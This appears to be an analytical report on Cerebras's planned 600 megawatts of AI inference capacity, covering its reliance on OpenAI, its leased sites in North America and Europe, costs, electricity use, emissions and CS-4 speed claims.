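A company that leases hundreds of megawatts needs to know that someone will pay for them. On this view, OpenAI makes the 600-megawatt target possible. The research firm Sacra argues that the deal runs long enough to support major construction through 2028 (*Cerebras secures multiyear OpenAI inference agreement*). Landlords and banks can look at a take-or-pay contract with a well-known customer, and OpenAI's loan gave Cerebras money to start before the stock listing. Cerebras's current revenue also depends less on any one customer than it used to. OpenAI supplied 34% of it in the third quarter of 2026 (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*), compared with G42's 85% in 2024.

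However, OpenAI's share is likely to rise as Cerebras delivers more tranches. When the deal became public in January, some analysts questioned whether OpenAI could pay for all the computing it had ordered (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. In April, the semiconductor research firm TechInsights called customer concentration a significant risk that Cerebras had not addressed (*Cerebras S-1, Episode Two*, 2026).

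The concern returned in December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its target for the fourth quarter. Cerebras shares fell nearly 18% the next day, even though the company had announced its partnership with Nvidia earlier that week. Oracle's fell more than 9%. According to Prior, OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November, a rate that had barely changed since September.

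At the rough price above, all 750 megawatts would cost OpenAI about $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year. That is 38% to 51% of its 2025 revenue, but 10% to 13% of revenue at the November rate. OpenAI could probably afford the Cerebras contract if it were its only commitment, but it has made much larger ones elsewhere. Ratings agency S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's order backlog, which has since reached $664 billion. If OpenAI had to cut its spending, Cerebras would be competing with several other suppliers for the money.

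Delays by Cerebras make this risk worse. OpenAI has to pay for capacity delivered on time even if its plans change, but it can cancel a tranche that is late enough. A customer that needs the machines would probably accept the delay and take the credits, but it might prefer to cancel if it were short of money. The shortage of data-center space and the doubts about OpenAI's revenue are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

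Cerebras would have some protection if OpenAI canceled. At the end of June, it had enough cash and short-term investments to repay the loan several times over, and it could offer the empty space to customers it is now unable to serve. But it would still owe rent on its data centers, under leases that generally last longer than its customer contracts and are hard to end early. It might easily find new customers for a few tens of megawatts in a market that is short of capacity, but replacing OpenAI would mean finding buyers for 500 megawatts, five times what the central estimate leaves for all of Cerebras's other customers.

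## Where the data centers are and who pays for them

Cerebras's August release gave a total of more than 600 megawatts but did not list the sites. Announcements and trade reports identify some of them, and those with a known size account for at most about 38% of the total.

### Sites in North America

The Oklahoma City data center is already open, and its chillers limit its computers to roughly 21 megawatts.

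A larger site is under development in Columbiana, Alabama, where Cerebras has leased 40 megawatts from the developer Digi Power X, according to Oladimeji's *Cerebras Secures 40MW at Digi Power X Alabama Facility* (2026). Digi Power X plans to deliver 15 megawatts first and 25 later. The lease is worth $1.1 billion over its initial ten years, or $2.5 billion with extensions.

Cerebras's share of its Canadian site is less clear. In March 2026, the data-center directory Baxtel reported that Cerebras would be a tenant at a 300-megawatt Bell Canada facility in Saskatchewan. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, is also likely to lease space there. Cerebras was planning another data center in Manitoba.

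### The European plan

In July 2026, Cerebras said it would have 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027, and that the first of it would be online by the end of 2026. StorageNewsletter's *RAISE Summit 2026* (2026), an edited version of the company's press release, mentions France, Norway and Finland, and says some of the capacity should serve OpenAI. Feldman said Cerebras was still "contracting significant capacity for 2027", so some leases had probably not been signed yet. The trade site Datacenter Forum said it was unclear which operators Cerebras would work with.

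On September 1, Cerebras (2026) announced one of the data centers, in Mikkeli, a town in eastern Finland. Compute Nordic Finland is developing the site and will run it. The site is to grow in phases from 50 megawatts to 80 and then 165. Construction of the first phase had begun by then, but the announcement gives no completion date for any phase.

If all of Mikkeli is ready by the end of 2027, France and Norway together need to supply only 35 megawatts to reach 200. If only 80 megawatts are ready there by then, the two countries need to supply 120. Cerebras has announced much less about them, so the speed of construction in Mikkeli largely determines whether the European plan is realistic.

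### How much of the 600 megawatts has an address

| Place | Landlord or developer | Megawatts for Cerebras | Timing and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, US | — | Up to about 21, judging by its cooling | Open | Xie and colleagues |
| Columbiana, Alabama, US | Digi Power X | 40 | Under development, in two phases | Oladimeji |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | Bell Canada | Unknown share of 300 | Announced in March 2026 | Baxtel |
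| Manitoba, Canada | — | Unknown | Planned as of March 2026 | Baxtel |
| France | — | Unknown share of Europe's 200 | Planned by the end of 2027 | StorageNewsletter |
| Norway | — | Unknown share of Europe's 200 | Planned for 2027 | StorageNewsletter |
| Mikkeli, Finland | Compute Nordic Finland | 165 | First 50 under construction, later phases undated | Cerebras |

The sites with a known size add up to about 226 megawatts, which leaves 374 of the 600 unaccounted for. If only the first phase in Mikkeli is ready by the end of 2027, the total falls to 111 megawatts and the gap grows to 489. Bell's site in Saskatchewan could close much of that gap. Half of the site, for example, would add 150 megawatts.

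Most of the missing capacity is probably in North America. If Europe's 200 megawatts are part of the 600, about 400 must be elsewhere, and Oklahoma City and Alabama supply only 61 of those. In June the company was also considering Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Singapore, India and Indonesia, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026). Those talks were at an early stage, so they probably added little to the total seven weeks later.

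Some of the missing megawatts may be in smaller or older sites whose leases were never announced. Outsiders can follow building permits and construction only at sites they can identify, so for well over half of the target they have to rely on the company's own total.

The capacity figures for the two largest known leases, in Alabama and Finland, are for IT load. If Cerebras added up leases like these to get its 600 megawatts, that total is also IT load.

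### Long leases, fit-outs and rented machines

Cerebras gets most of its space through long leases. The Finnish contracts run for seven years and the Alabama lease for ten, while OpenAI commits to each tranche for only three or four. If an OpenAI tranche filled the Alabama site from the first day and ran for the maximum of five years, Cerebras would still owe about $550 million in rent when OpenAI left, assuming the rent is the same every year. It would then need a new customer for the five-year-old machines or new machines for the building.

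Many leased buildings also need refitting. Cerebras bills certain customers, including OpenAI, for some of the cost of setting up and running data centers. In the second quarter of 2026, it billed $14.5 million for costs of $14.1 million, according to its August results. The company expects these bills to grow significantly as it installs more of OpenAI's capacity in its own cloud.

In some cases the customer supplies the building. By late June, Cerebras had signed a definitive agreement with AWS to install systems in Amazon's data centers, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

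Cerebras is renting back systems it had sold because the quickest option is to rent machines that are already installed and running. Dina reported that in June the company expected its core gross margin, an adjusted measure of the share of revenue left after direct costs, to fall from 46.5% in the first quarter to between 36% and 38% in the second. The actual second-quarter margin was 40.6%.

The cloud business accounted for most of the drop. The company's accounts imply that the cloud business's core gross margin fell from 52.9% to 41.8%, within the 10 to 15 percentage point decline that Komin had predicted. Because the cloud supplied 61% of core revenue, this lowered the whole company's margin by almost 7 points. Some of this was the cost of preparing new data centers. If rent accounted for about 5 percentage points, it cost Cerebras roughly $10 million in the quarter.

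Cerebras can easily afford to rent systems from its customers, but it is limited more by how many they own and are willing to give up. In August it forecast a margin of 38% to 40% for the third quarter, so it didn't expect the pressure on its margin to ease quickly.

### What sets the opening date

A new data center needs land, permits, a grid connection, transformers, cooling equipment and a building before anyone can install computers, though some of this work can overlap.

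The Mikkeli site shows how early data center development starts. *Compute Nordic gets permission to build 212 MW data center in Finland* (w.media, 2026) reports that Compute Nordic had construction permits and signed power agreements for 212 megawatts of IT capacity there by January 2026, eight months before Cerebras announced its deal. That removed two common causes of delay, at least on paper, but a power agreement still has to become a working connection, which can require new lines or a substation, and large transformers are usually built to order. When Cerebras announced the site in September, sixteen months remained until the end of 2027, and the developer was still building the first of three phases.

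An existing building already has land and usually some power, so it can be ready sooner than a new one. But an older data center designed for air-cooled servers may need new pipes, pumps and chillers, and more electrical equipment to power such dense machines.

"Buildings are the limiting factor," Feldman said in June, and Cerebras told investors that neither wafers nor demand was the main constraint. According to Converge Digest, the company described the competition for space as a "dog fight". These statements don't distinguish a shortage of construction from a shortage of power. The difference matters because a company with plenty of cash can pay builders to work longer shifts, but it often can't pay to move up a grid operator's queue.

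The CS-4 could shorten the last step, installation. Because crews can set up its racks before the processors arrive, they can work in the building while the factory is still making the chips. A 50-megawatt hall would hold about 385 racks at 130 kilowatts each. Suppose, with invented working speeds, that the landlord hands over such a hall on November 1, 2027, and ten crews work every day:

- If each crew needs two days per rack, the last rack is ready in mid-January 2028, after the deadline.
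- If each crew can finish two racks a day, the last one is ready around November 20.

In this example, the whole hall would be running by the end of 2027 only with faster installation. If the landlord were three months late, faster installation would make no difference. The benefit also depends on how many CS-4s Cerebras can supply, since a hall of CS-3s would take longer to install.

### Wafers and factories

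If the 600 megawatts is IT load, filling it would take about 26,000 CS-3s with one wafer each, or 4,400 to 4,800 racks of CS-4s containing 13,300 to 14,400 wafers in total. The actual number of wafers will be between those two totals, and Cerebras has already installed some of the machines.

Either number is small for TSMC, which produces millions of wafers a year, though Cerebras didn't say in August how many it had secured. Other AI chip makers compete for high-bandwidth memory, CoWoS (TSMC's technique for joining processors and memory chips in one package) and TSMC's 3-nanometer production process. Cerebras's machines use none of these, and their chips are made with an older 5-nanometer process.

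This is an advantage while those parts are scarce, but it doesn't extend to everything Cerebras plans to sell. When Cerebras pairs its systems with AMD, Amazon or Nvidia chips, those chips use high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage could delay the combined systems even if Cerebras had finished its part.

Cerebras uses contract manufacturers to turn its wafers into complete computers. The planned tenfold increase in manufacturing capacity depends on new production lines at three of them, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. Actual output also depends on the supply of parts and how many machines pass their tests.

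In June Cerebras expected its hardware revenue to fall over the next few quarters, partly because it was sending more of its production to its own cloud. If it had had plenty of machines, it wouldn't have had to choose between selling them and using them itself. So Cerebras was probably short of machines too, although data-center space was the main constraint. The new factory lines should ease the machine shortage, unless space suddenly becomes easier to find and demand for machines grows faster than production.

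### What 600 megawatts would cost

The best available figure for the cost of the buildings comes from Mikkeli. In its announcement, Cerebras cited an estimate, based on a 2025 study by the engineering consultancy Ramboll, of €1.0 billion to €1.7 billion for the full 165 megawatts, or €6.1 million to €10.3 million per megawatt. Cerebras didn't say in the announcement whether the estimate includes computers. It probably doesn't include Cerebras's own, since Ramboll published the study a year before the deal.

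The cost of the computers isn't public, but the OpenAI contract gives a rough ceiling. OpenAI pays about $20 billion for 750 megawatts, or around $27 million per megawatt over three or four years. The Alabama lease costs $2.75 million per megawatt per year, so rent at that rate would take $8 million to $11 million of the fee, leaving $16 million to $18 million. If the machines cost more than that, Cerebras would lose money on the initial term, even before paying for staff and electricity.

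The table applies these figures to all 600 megawatts, assuming an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro:

| | Per megawatt | For 600 megawatts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | $7 million to $12 million | $4.2 billion to $7.1 billion | Mostly the landlords, who recover it through rent |
| Computers | At most $16 million to $18 million | At most $9 billion to $11 billion | Cerebras |
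| Rent | $2.75 million a year | $1.65 billion a year | Cerebras, with some reimbursed by customers |

These are rough estimates. The building costs come from one project in Finland and the rent from one in Alabama, where the price may cover more than the space. The computers could also cost much less than the ceiling, because Cerebras presumably expects to profit from the OpenAI contract.

Cerebras held $8.6 billion at the end of June 2026. About $0.7 billion of that was restricted cash, which it can use only for particular purposes, so it could spend $7.9 billion freely. It also had a five-year credit line of up to $850 million from a group of banks. Cerebras said the credit line would help pay for more data-center capacity, and its June balance sheet shows no borrowing under it. The unrestricted money and the credit line together come to about $8.8 billion.

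Cerebras's available funds are slightly less than the most the computers could cost. It can therefore probably pay for most or all of them with what it already has, especially since customers will start paying for the first ones before it buys the last. It can afford the target only because it leases the buildings. Putting them up itself could bring the total to as much as $18 billion, about twice its available funds.

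Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, including $417 million in the second quarter. At the second-quarter rate, it would spend another $2.5 billion by the end of 2027. If the machines cost close to the ceiling, it would have to spend about four times as fast.

Rent is a heavier long-term burden. In its first-quarter filing, Cerebras reported that it had signed leases in the second quarter that it can't cancel. They all start in 2026, and their payments total about $1.6 billion. At the Alabama price, that would pay for only about 58 megawatts for ten years. Even if the other leases are much cheaper, most of the rent for 600 megawatts must be in leases that this figure excludes, such as those signed in other quarters or starting in 2027.

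The balance sheet shows even less of the commitment. Cerebras recorded lease liabilities of $569 million at the end of June, more than double the $262 million at the end of 2025. A lease is recorded only when it starts, so the total excludes unfinished buildings. If all 600 megawatts cost as much per megawatt as the Alabama site, the yearly rent would equal more than 60% of the $2.6 billion in core revenue Cerebras is targeting for 2027. It would pay much less rent that year because many of the leases would start partway through it. Cerebras would owe the full amount each year from 2028, when it would need all of the space to be earning money.

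Cerebras could also sell more shares, but this has become less attractive. In November it raised its annual sales forecast and reported an unexpected profit, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026). Even so, in early December the shares traded far below their May listing price. Selling another 34.5 million shares, as many as in the listing, would raise about $3.6 billion at the December 4 price, compared with $6.4 billion in May.

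## How much electricity 600 megawatts would use

At full power all year, 600 megawatts would use about 5.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, roughly as much as 500,000 American homes. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. Cerebras gave no energy figure with its capacity total in August, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how heavily the machines are used and where the company measures their power.

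### The annual total

Energy is power multiplied by time, and a year has 365 × 24 = 8,760 hours:

600 MW × 8,760 hours = 5,256,000 megawatt-hours, or about 5.3 TWh

Few data centers run at full power all the time. Customers send fewer requests at some hours, and operators keep some machines free for busy periods and repairs. At an assumed average load of 80%, the total falls to 4.2 TWh.

If the 600 megawatts is IT load, the buildings would draw 600 × 1.2 = 720 megawatts at an assumed PUE of 1.2.

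| What the 600 MW measures | Power of the buildings | Full load all year | 80% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole buildings | 600 MW | 5.3 TWh | 4.2 TWh |
| IT load, PUE of 1.2 | 720 MW | 6.3 TWh | 5.0 TWh |

The second row is more likely, because Cerebras's leases in Alabama and Finland count IT load. That row's 80% figure is slightly too low, since the power used by pumps and transformers doesn't fall in proportion to the computers' use. The PUE will also differ between sites, because cold outside air can provide much of the cooling in Finland that chillers provide in Oklahoma. At full load, a PUE of 1.1 would give 5.8 TWh a year and a PUE of 1.3 would give 6.8 TWh.

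Cerebras can't use this much in 2027, even if it meets its target, because many of the sites will open during the year, and capacity that it has only signed for uses almost no electricity. If, to take an invented example, its running capacity rose steadily from 100 megawatts on January 1, 2027, to 600 on December 31, it would average 350 megawatts, which comes to 3.1 TWh for the year at full load. The first full year at 600 megawatts would be 2028.

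### How many machines the power would run

Xie and colleagues' figure of 125 to 135 kilowatts for a CS-4 rack is its thermal design power. This is the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove, so average use should be lower. Cerebras described the rack's power supplies in detail in its technical post of August 2026, but gave no total for the rack.

Cerebras said that each CS-4 wafer receives nearly twice as much power as before, which allows a rough check. Three wafers at exactly twice the CS-3's 23 kilowatts would draw 138 kilowatts, just above SemiAnalysis's range. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gave the same 23 kilowatts as the maximum for the CS-2, the CS-3's predecessor, and Cerebras promoted the CS-3 at its launch as doubling performance without the rise in power that GPUs needed.

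At 130 kilowatts per rack, the middle of the range, 600 megawatts of IT load would run about 4,615 racks (600,000 ÷ 130), with three wafers in each. If the 600 megawatts covers whole buildings with a PUE of 1.2, only 500 megawatts reaches the computers.

| | 600 MW is IT load | 600 MW is whole buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 600 MW | 500 MW |
| If all are CS-4s | 4,600 racks, 13,800 wafers | 3,850 racks, 11,500 wafers |
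| If all are CS-3s | 13,000 racks, 26,100 wafers | 10,900 racks, 21,700 wafers |

The real numbers will be lower, because network switches, storage and ordinary servers also count as IT load. If that equipment used 10% of the power, 600 megawatts would run about 4,150 CS-4 racks instead of 4,600. At sites where AMD, Amazon or Nvidia chips process the prompts, those chips would use a much larger share of the power.

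Cerebras removed the pumps and heat exchangers from the rack in the CS-4 because newer data centers have their own, according to Xie and colleagues. Electricity for pumping therefore counts toward the building's overhead instead of the IT load, so a site full of CS-4s could have a slightly higher PUE than one full of CS-3s without wasting any more power.

Cerebras will almost certainly have a mix of CS-3s and CS-4s at the end of 2027, since it has little reason to throw out working CS-3s while it is short of machines. If the two models each used half of a 600-megawatt IT load, Cerebras would have about 13,000 CS-3s and 2,300 CS-4 racks, or 20,000 wafers altogether.

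The mixture of machines has little effect on how much electricity Cerebras uses. The company will presumably fill whatever power it leases, so more efficient machines would produce more tokens from the same 600 megawatts. They would save electricity only if Cerebras had too few customers to use all that power or leased less space.

### Compared with homes and other data centers

An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing 5.3 TWh by that gives the figure of 500,000 homes, and the other cases in the first table give 400,000 to 600,000. The United States has more than 130 million households, so Cerebras would use about as much electricity as 0.4% of them.

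The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024 and projected 945 TWh for 2030. Steady growth between those figures would put 2026 use at about 550 TWh. Cerebras's 5.3 TWh would be about 1% of that, a large share for a company that opened its inference cloud in 2024.

Among AI builders, 600 megawatts is no longer unusual. The city council of Independence, Missouri, approved a campus of up to 1.2 gigawatts for Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to World Construction Network's *Nebius to build AI factory*. That campus could have twice the capacity Cerebras plans for all its sites together. Nebius is also building a site of up to 310 megawatts in Lappeenranta, Finland. Using the IEA's measure of data center size, Euronews (2026) compared the Finnish site to three hyperscale data centers, the kind that the largest cloud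 companies run. By the same measure, Cerebras's target is equivalent to about six hyperscale data centers.

Two other developers each plan a Finnish campus with about as much power capacity as Cerebras's whole target. Pure Data Centres Group plans one in Seinäjoki that would grow beyond 550 megawatts, according to Power Technology's *Pure DC plans $1.72bn AI data centre campus in Finland* (2026). The French developer Sesterce wants to turn a former paper mill in Jämsä into a 600-megawatt campus for more than €10 billion, starting with 200 megawatts, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews's *Sesterce за €10 млрд переделает финскую бумажную фабрику в ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Both figures are planned maximums, and developers often build less than they announce.

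### Why location matters more than the total

Cerebras plans to use many smaller sites, which makes its 600 megawatts easier for grids to supply, though each site still needs its own connection. If the load were split among a dozen sites in several countries, it might need few new power lines. Putting it all at one site would take about the output of a large gas-fired plant, along with the lines to carry it.

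At a PUE of 1.2, the full 165 megawatts in Mikkeli, Finland, would draw 198 megawatts and use up to 1.7 TWh a year. That is about 2% of the electricity Finland uses, but only about 0.04% of what the United States uses.

Other developers also want Finnish power. Converge Digest's *Nebius, Microsoft and TikTok Drive Finland's AI Data Center Surge* reports that Fingrid, the national grid operator, is processing connection requests for about 24 gigawatts, mostly because of data centers. That is more electricity than Finland has ever used at one time. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often apply before they have customers or money. But Fingrid has to study the requests, and the projects that go ahead will compete for the same lines. The Aurora Line, a new connection to Sweden that opened in 2025, added 800 to 900 megawatts of capacity, and Mikkeli alone could use nearly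 a quarter of that. Fingrid plans to reinforce the grid in southern Finland between 2027 and 2029, so some of the work will finish after Cerebras's deadline. Compute Nordic already has power agreements for Mikkeli, which puts it ahead of developers who are still waiting.

The effect on prices is also mostly local. In a wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed at a given time usually sets the price for everyone in that area. A data center that runs day and night adds to demand in every hour, including the cold, windless hours when Finland is short of power. Where cheap supply is plentiful, the same data center may hardly affect the price. Households can also pay for new power lines, depending on how regulators divide the cost.

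At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American factories pay, 5.3 TWh would cost about $420 million a year. That is about a quarter of the rent estimated earlier for all 600 megawatts. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $53 million a year. Cerebras has told investors that its data-center energy costs have already risen.

### Emissions

The carbon dioxide emitted in generating 5.3 TWh depends mainly on which grids supply it. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and wind, and France gets about two-thirds from nuclear plants. Finland uses mostly nuclear, wind and hydropower, with some wood and other biomass.

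The known American sites are on grids that burn more fossil fuel. Besides Oklahoma City and Alabama, they include Santa Clara and Stockton in California, Dallas in Texas, and Minneapolis, according to ServerNews' *Cerebras получит 165-МВт дата-центр в Финляндии* (2026). Gas is the largest source of electricity in Alabama, Oklahoma and Texas, though Alabama also has large nuclear plants, and Oklahoma and Texas have a lot of wind power. California and Minnesota burn gas too, but California also gets a lot of its electricity from solar power, and Minnesota from wind and nuclear power.

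In Canada, Manitoba and Quebec get almost all their electricity from hydropower, while Saskatchewan relies mainly on gas and coal. Cerebras plans to lease space in Montreal, Quebec.

The estimates below assume 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for the Nordic countries and France, 350 for the United States and 600 for Saskatchewan. These are rounded averages for power plant emissions and exclude emissions from gas leaks, data center construction and chip manufacturing. The estimates also assume that 600 megawatts is the power used by whole buildings at full load. The second row, for example, is 5.3 TWh × 250 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 1.3 million tonnes.

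| Where the 600 MW runs | Average (grams per kWh) | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| All in the Nordic countries and France | 50 | 0.3 million tonnes |
| 200 MW in Europe, 400 MW in the US | 250 | 1.3 million tonnes |
| 200 MW in Europe, 250 MW in the US, 150 MW in Saskatchewan | 313 | 1.6 million tonnes |
| All in the US | 350 | 1.8 million tonnes |

The two middle rows are the most realistic, since Cerebras plans 200 megawatts in Europe. The third row covers the case where Cerebras takes half of Bell's Saskatchewan site and the site uses ordinary grid power. More space in Manitoba or Montreal would lower the total. With the load and PUE varied as in the first table, the second row ranges from 1.1 to 1.6 million tonnes. Location is still the most important unknown, because moving all the machines from the United States to the Nordic countries and France would cut emissions by about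 85%.

By this measure, the European expansion makes Cerebras's electricity cleaner on average. In 2025 the company planned six new data centers with 85% of their total capacity in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras just announced 6 new AI datacenters*. If 200 of the 600 megawatts are in Europe, the American share is at most two-thirds.

However, average emissions may understate how much a new data center in Europe would add. Norway and France export electricity. If a data center there uses power that would otherwise have been sold abroad, the buyer may burn more gas or coal instead. The added emissions would then exceed 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, unless Cerebras or its landlords also paid for new clean power plants.

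### Power sources and water

Cerebras has announced little about where its electricity comes from. When Cerebras (2026) presented its European plan in July, Feldman said customers wanted AI that was "powered responsibly", but the company did not name a power source. It did not name one for Mikkeli in September either. It did not mention on-site generation, such as gas turbines, solar panels or backup diesel generators, in either announcement.

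Some owners of similar sites are more specific. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI promises that its data center in Narvik will run entirely on renewable power, citing the area's hydropower. Cerebras may have similar arrangements through its landlords, who often buy the electricity. Without a named supplier or contract, though, outsiders can only use the local grid average, as the table does.

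Cerebras plans a closed cooling loop in Mikkeli that reuses the same water instead of constantly drawing on the town's supply. It didn't say how much water the site would use. Compute Nordic's design combines liquid cooling at the chips with heat exchangers in the rack doors, w.media reported.

A closed loop carries heat away from the computers, but the building still has to release it. Dry coolers do this by blowing outside air over pipes and use almost no water. Cooling towers evaporate water, which can save electricity in hot weather. Evaporating one liter removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a building cooled entirely by evaporation would need roughly 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. An IT load of 600 megawatts at full power uses 5.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would require about 8 billion liters of water. Actual use should be far lower, especially in Finland, where the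 air is cold enough for dry cooling most of the time.

The Stockton site's water use is unusual. The site is a floating data center, built by Nautilus, that uses river water for cooling and returns it slightly warmer. Such a site can take in a lot of water while consuming very little, so a single figure for water use could be misleading unless Cerebras specified whether it meant water taken in or water consumed.

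Cerebras also designed the Mikkeli site so that the surrounding community can use its waste heat. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so at full size the site could supply up to about 165 megawatts of heat. Finnish towns often heat buildings through networks of hot-water pipes, but Mikkeli has only about 50,000 people and needs little heating in summer. The water leaving the computers may also be too cool for the pipes without heat pumps, which use more electricity. Heat recovery could replace some of the fuel the town burns, but it wouldn't reduce the data center's electricity use.

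## Technical specifications and speed tests

Six hundred megawatts of compute uses about the same amount of electricity whichever machines Cerebras installs, but the machines determine how much text it produces and how fast. Cerebras's speed goal for the CS-5 is more than four times the speed it implies for the CS-3 and 2.3 times the speed it claims for the CS-4. These comparisons are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that chip makers often use for speed tests.

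### What limits speed per user

A model's active weights are the stored numbers it uses to produce a given token. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 70B, all the weights are active. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. About 5 billion of its 117 billion weights are active at a time.

Since the cores read the active weights again for every token, memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second) sets a ceiling:

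maximum speed per user = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. It fills four CS-3 wafers, but a token passes through them one after another, so only one wafer's bandwidth counts at any moment:

21,600,000 GB per second ÷ 140 GB = about 154,000 tokens per second

For a single Nvidia B200, which reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second, the same formula gives a maximum of 57 tokens per second. GPU operators raise this limit by splitting each layer across several GPUs, which read their parts at the same time.

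Cerebras's real speeds are far below the ceiling set by its memory bandwidth. When its service opened in August 2024, it ran this model at 450 tokens per second, according to Willison's *Cerebras Inference* (2024). TensorFeed gives a later figure of roughly 2,100. At that speed, each token takes 476 microseconds (millionths of a second), of which reading the weights takes only about 6.5. Memory bandwidth largely explains why GPUs are slower, but it is of little use in predicting how fast a Cerebras system will be. Xie and colleagues point out a similar gap for the CS-4, which has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip, while Cerebras claims at most 30 times the speed of GPUs.

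Communication takes some of the remaining time. Within each layer, the cores have to exchange results before the next layer can start, and moving a token to another wafer also takes time. At 5 microseconds per move, four wafers add 20 microseconds per token. Forty wafers would add 200, which would cap the speed at 5,000 tokens per second even if everything else took no time.

Long prompts also slow the model's output, because for each new token the model reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from AI coding tools, Xie and colleagues found a typical length of 96,300 tokens. Cerebras designed its service around an average of 64,000 tokens, and in May 2026 its public service accepted at most 128,000.

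Software can also raise or lower the speed. The rise from 450 to 2,100 tokens per second happened on the same generation of chip. Speculative decoding, a common technique, can exceed the speed the formula gives. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token.

### How the CS-4 doubles the speed of the same chip

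The CS-4's processor, which Cerebras calls the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same number of transistors and cores as the WSE-3, and the same memory and 5-nanometer process. According to The Next Web, The Register concluded that it is the existing chip with its clock raised from roughly 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz. The clock sets how many steps a core takes per second, so doubling it doubles both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

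| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock (estimate) | 1.4 GHz | 2.8 GHz |
| Power of the wafer alone (estimate) | 15 kW | 33 kW |
| Memory | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Bandwidth to other machines | 1.2 Tbit/s | 2.4 Tbit/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds at best |

The power estimates come from ServerNews' *Cerebras представила ИИ-стойки CS-4 с тремя разогнанными царь-ускорителями WSE-3 Turbo* (2026).

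The main difficulty is getting that much power into the wafer. The wafer runs at around 1 volt, so 33 kilowatts requires roughly 33,000 amps. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current through the same wiring would quadruple the loss. Cerebras reduced the resistance by putting the final power converters about 0.5 millimeters from the wafer, with no circuit board in between. On a conventional GPU board, Cerebras says, the distance is about 50 millimeters. The improvement over the CS-3 is less than this hundredfold difference, because the CS-3 already had its converters on the other side of the board from the wafer.

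Cerebras says the CS-4's wafer receives nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage. A chip's power use rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Doubling the clock speed at a constant voltage therefore doubles the power, and each calculation takes about as much energy as before. The higher clock speed makes the CS-4 faster, but the chip itself is hardly more efficient.

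The shorter delay between wafers helps large models most. According to Xie and colleagues, the delay falls to 2 microseconds only over direct links between wafers, and is still 3 microseconds through network switches. They call the improvement modest because many competitors measure the delay of their switches in nanoseconds. But with 40 wafers, cutting the delay from 5 microseconds to 2 saves 120 microseconds per token, a substantial share of the time per token at these speeds.

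In its post introducing the CS-4, Cerebras (2026) also claimed more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion weights, which it labeled an extrapolation from internal tests. The delay between wafers doesn't rule out that speed. At half a byte per weight, such a model would need at least 114 wafers. A token would spend about 230 of the 1,000 microseconds available moving between them if each move took about 2 microseconds, or 570 if each took 5.

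### The 4,400-token claim

Cerebras reported in its launch announcement that the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on GPT-OSS-120B, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems given identical prompts. It didn't specify prompt length or the number of simultaneous users. The company cautions in a footnote that results vary with the model, text length, numerical precision and how the operator sets up the service.

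The launch post credits its speed comparison to "Artificial analysis and internal benchmarking" but doesn't identify the source of each figure. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that tests AI services by sending them requests over the internet. In early August 2026, its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed Cerebras's service at 1,851 tokens per second with 10,000-token prompts, the best independent figure for Cerebras on this model. Its *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gave 1,652 for the same model with less reasoning. Both results predate the CS-4, so they must be from the CS-3. They make 4,400 tokens per second plausible, though somewhat high, for a machine with twice the clock speed.

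Cerebras's figure of 30 times faster depends heavily on which GPU service it chose for comparison. Dividing 4,400 by 30 gives about 147 tokens per second, which is ordinary for a GPU service. In the August listing, 14 services other than the chip makers Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq had a median speed of about 173 tokens per second. The fastest of the 14, Google's, reached 423, so the CS-4 would be about 10 times as fast. Fireworks, which runs on GPUs, reached 614 in the low-reasoning listing, and the CS-4 would be about 7 times as fast as that.

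In the August test, Cerebras took 1.84 seconds to produce a full answer of 500 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The first 0.49 seconds passed before the model wrote anything, and a faster writing speed doesn't shorten that wait. If Cerebras wrote four times as fast and the wait stayed the same, the full answer would take 0.83 seconds, which is 2.2 times as fast.

### The next two systems

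Cerebras plans to launch the CS-5 in 2027 with a new wafer-scale chip in the rack design it introduced with the CS-4. It aims for up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google, and up to 5,000 on the largest models.

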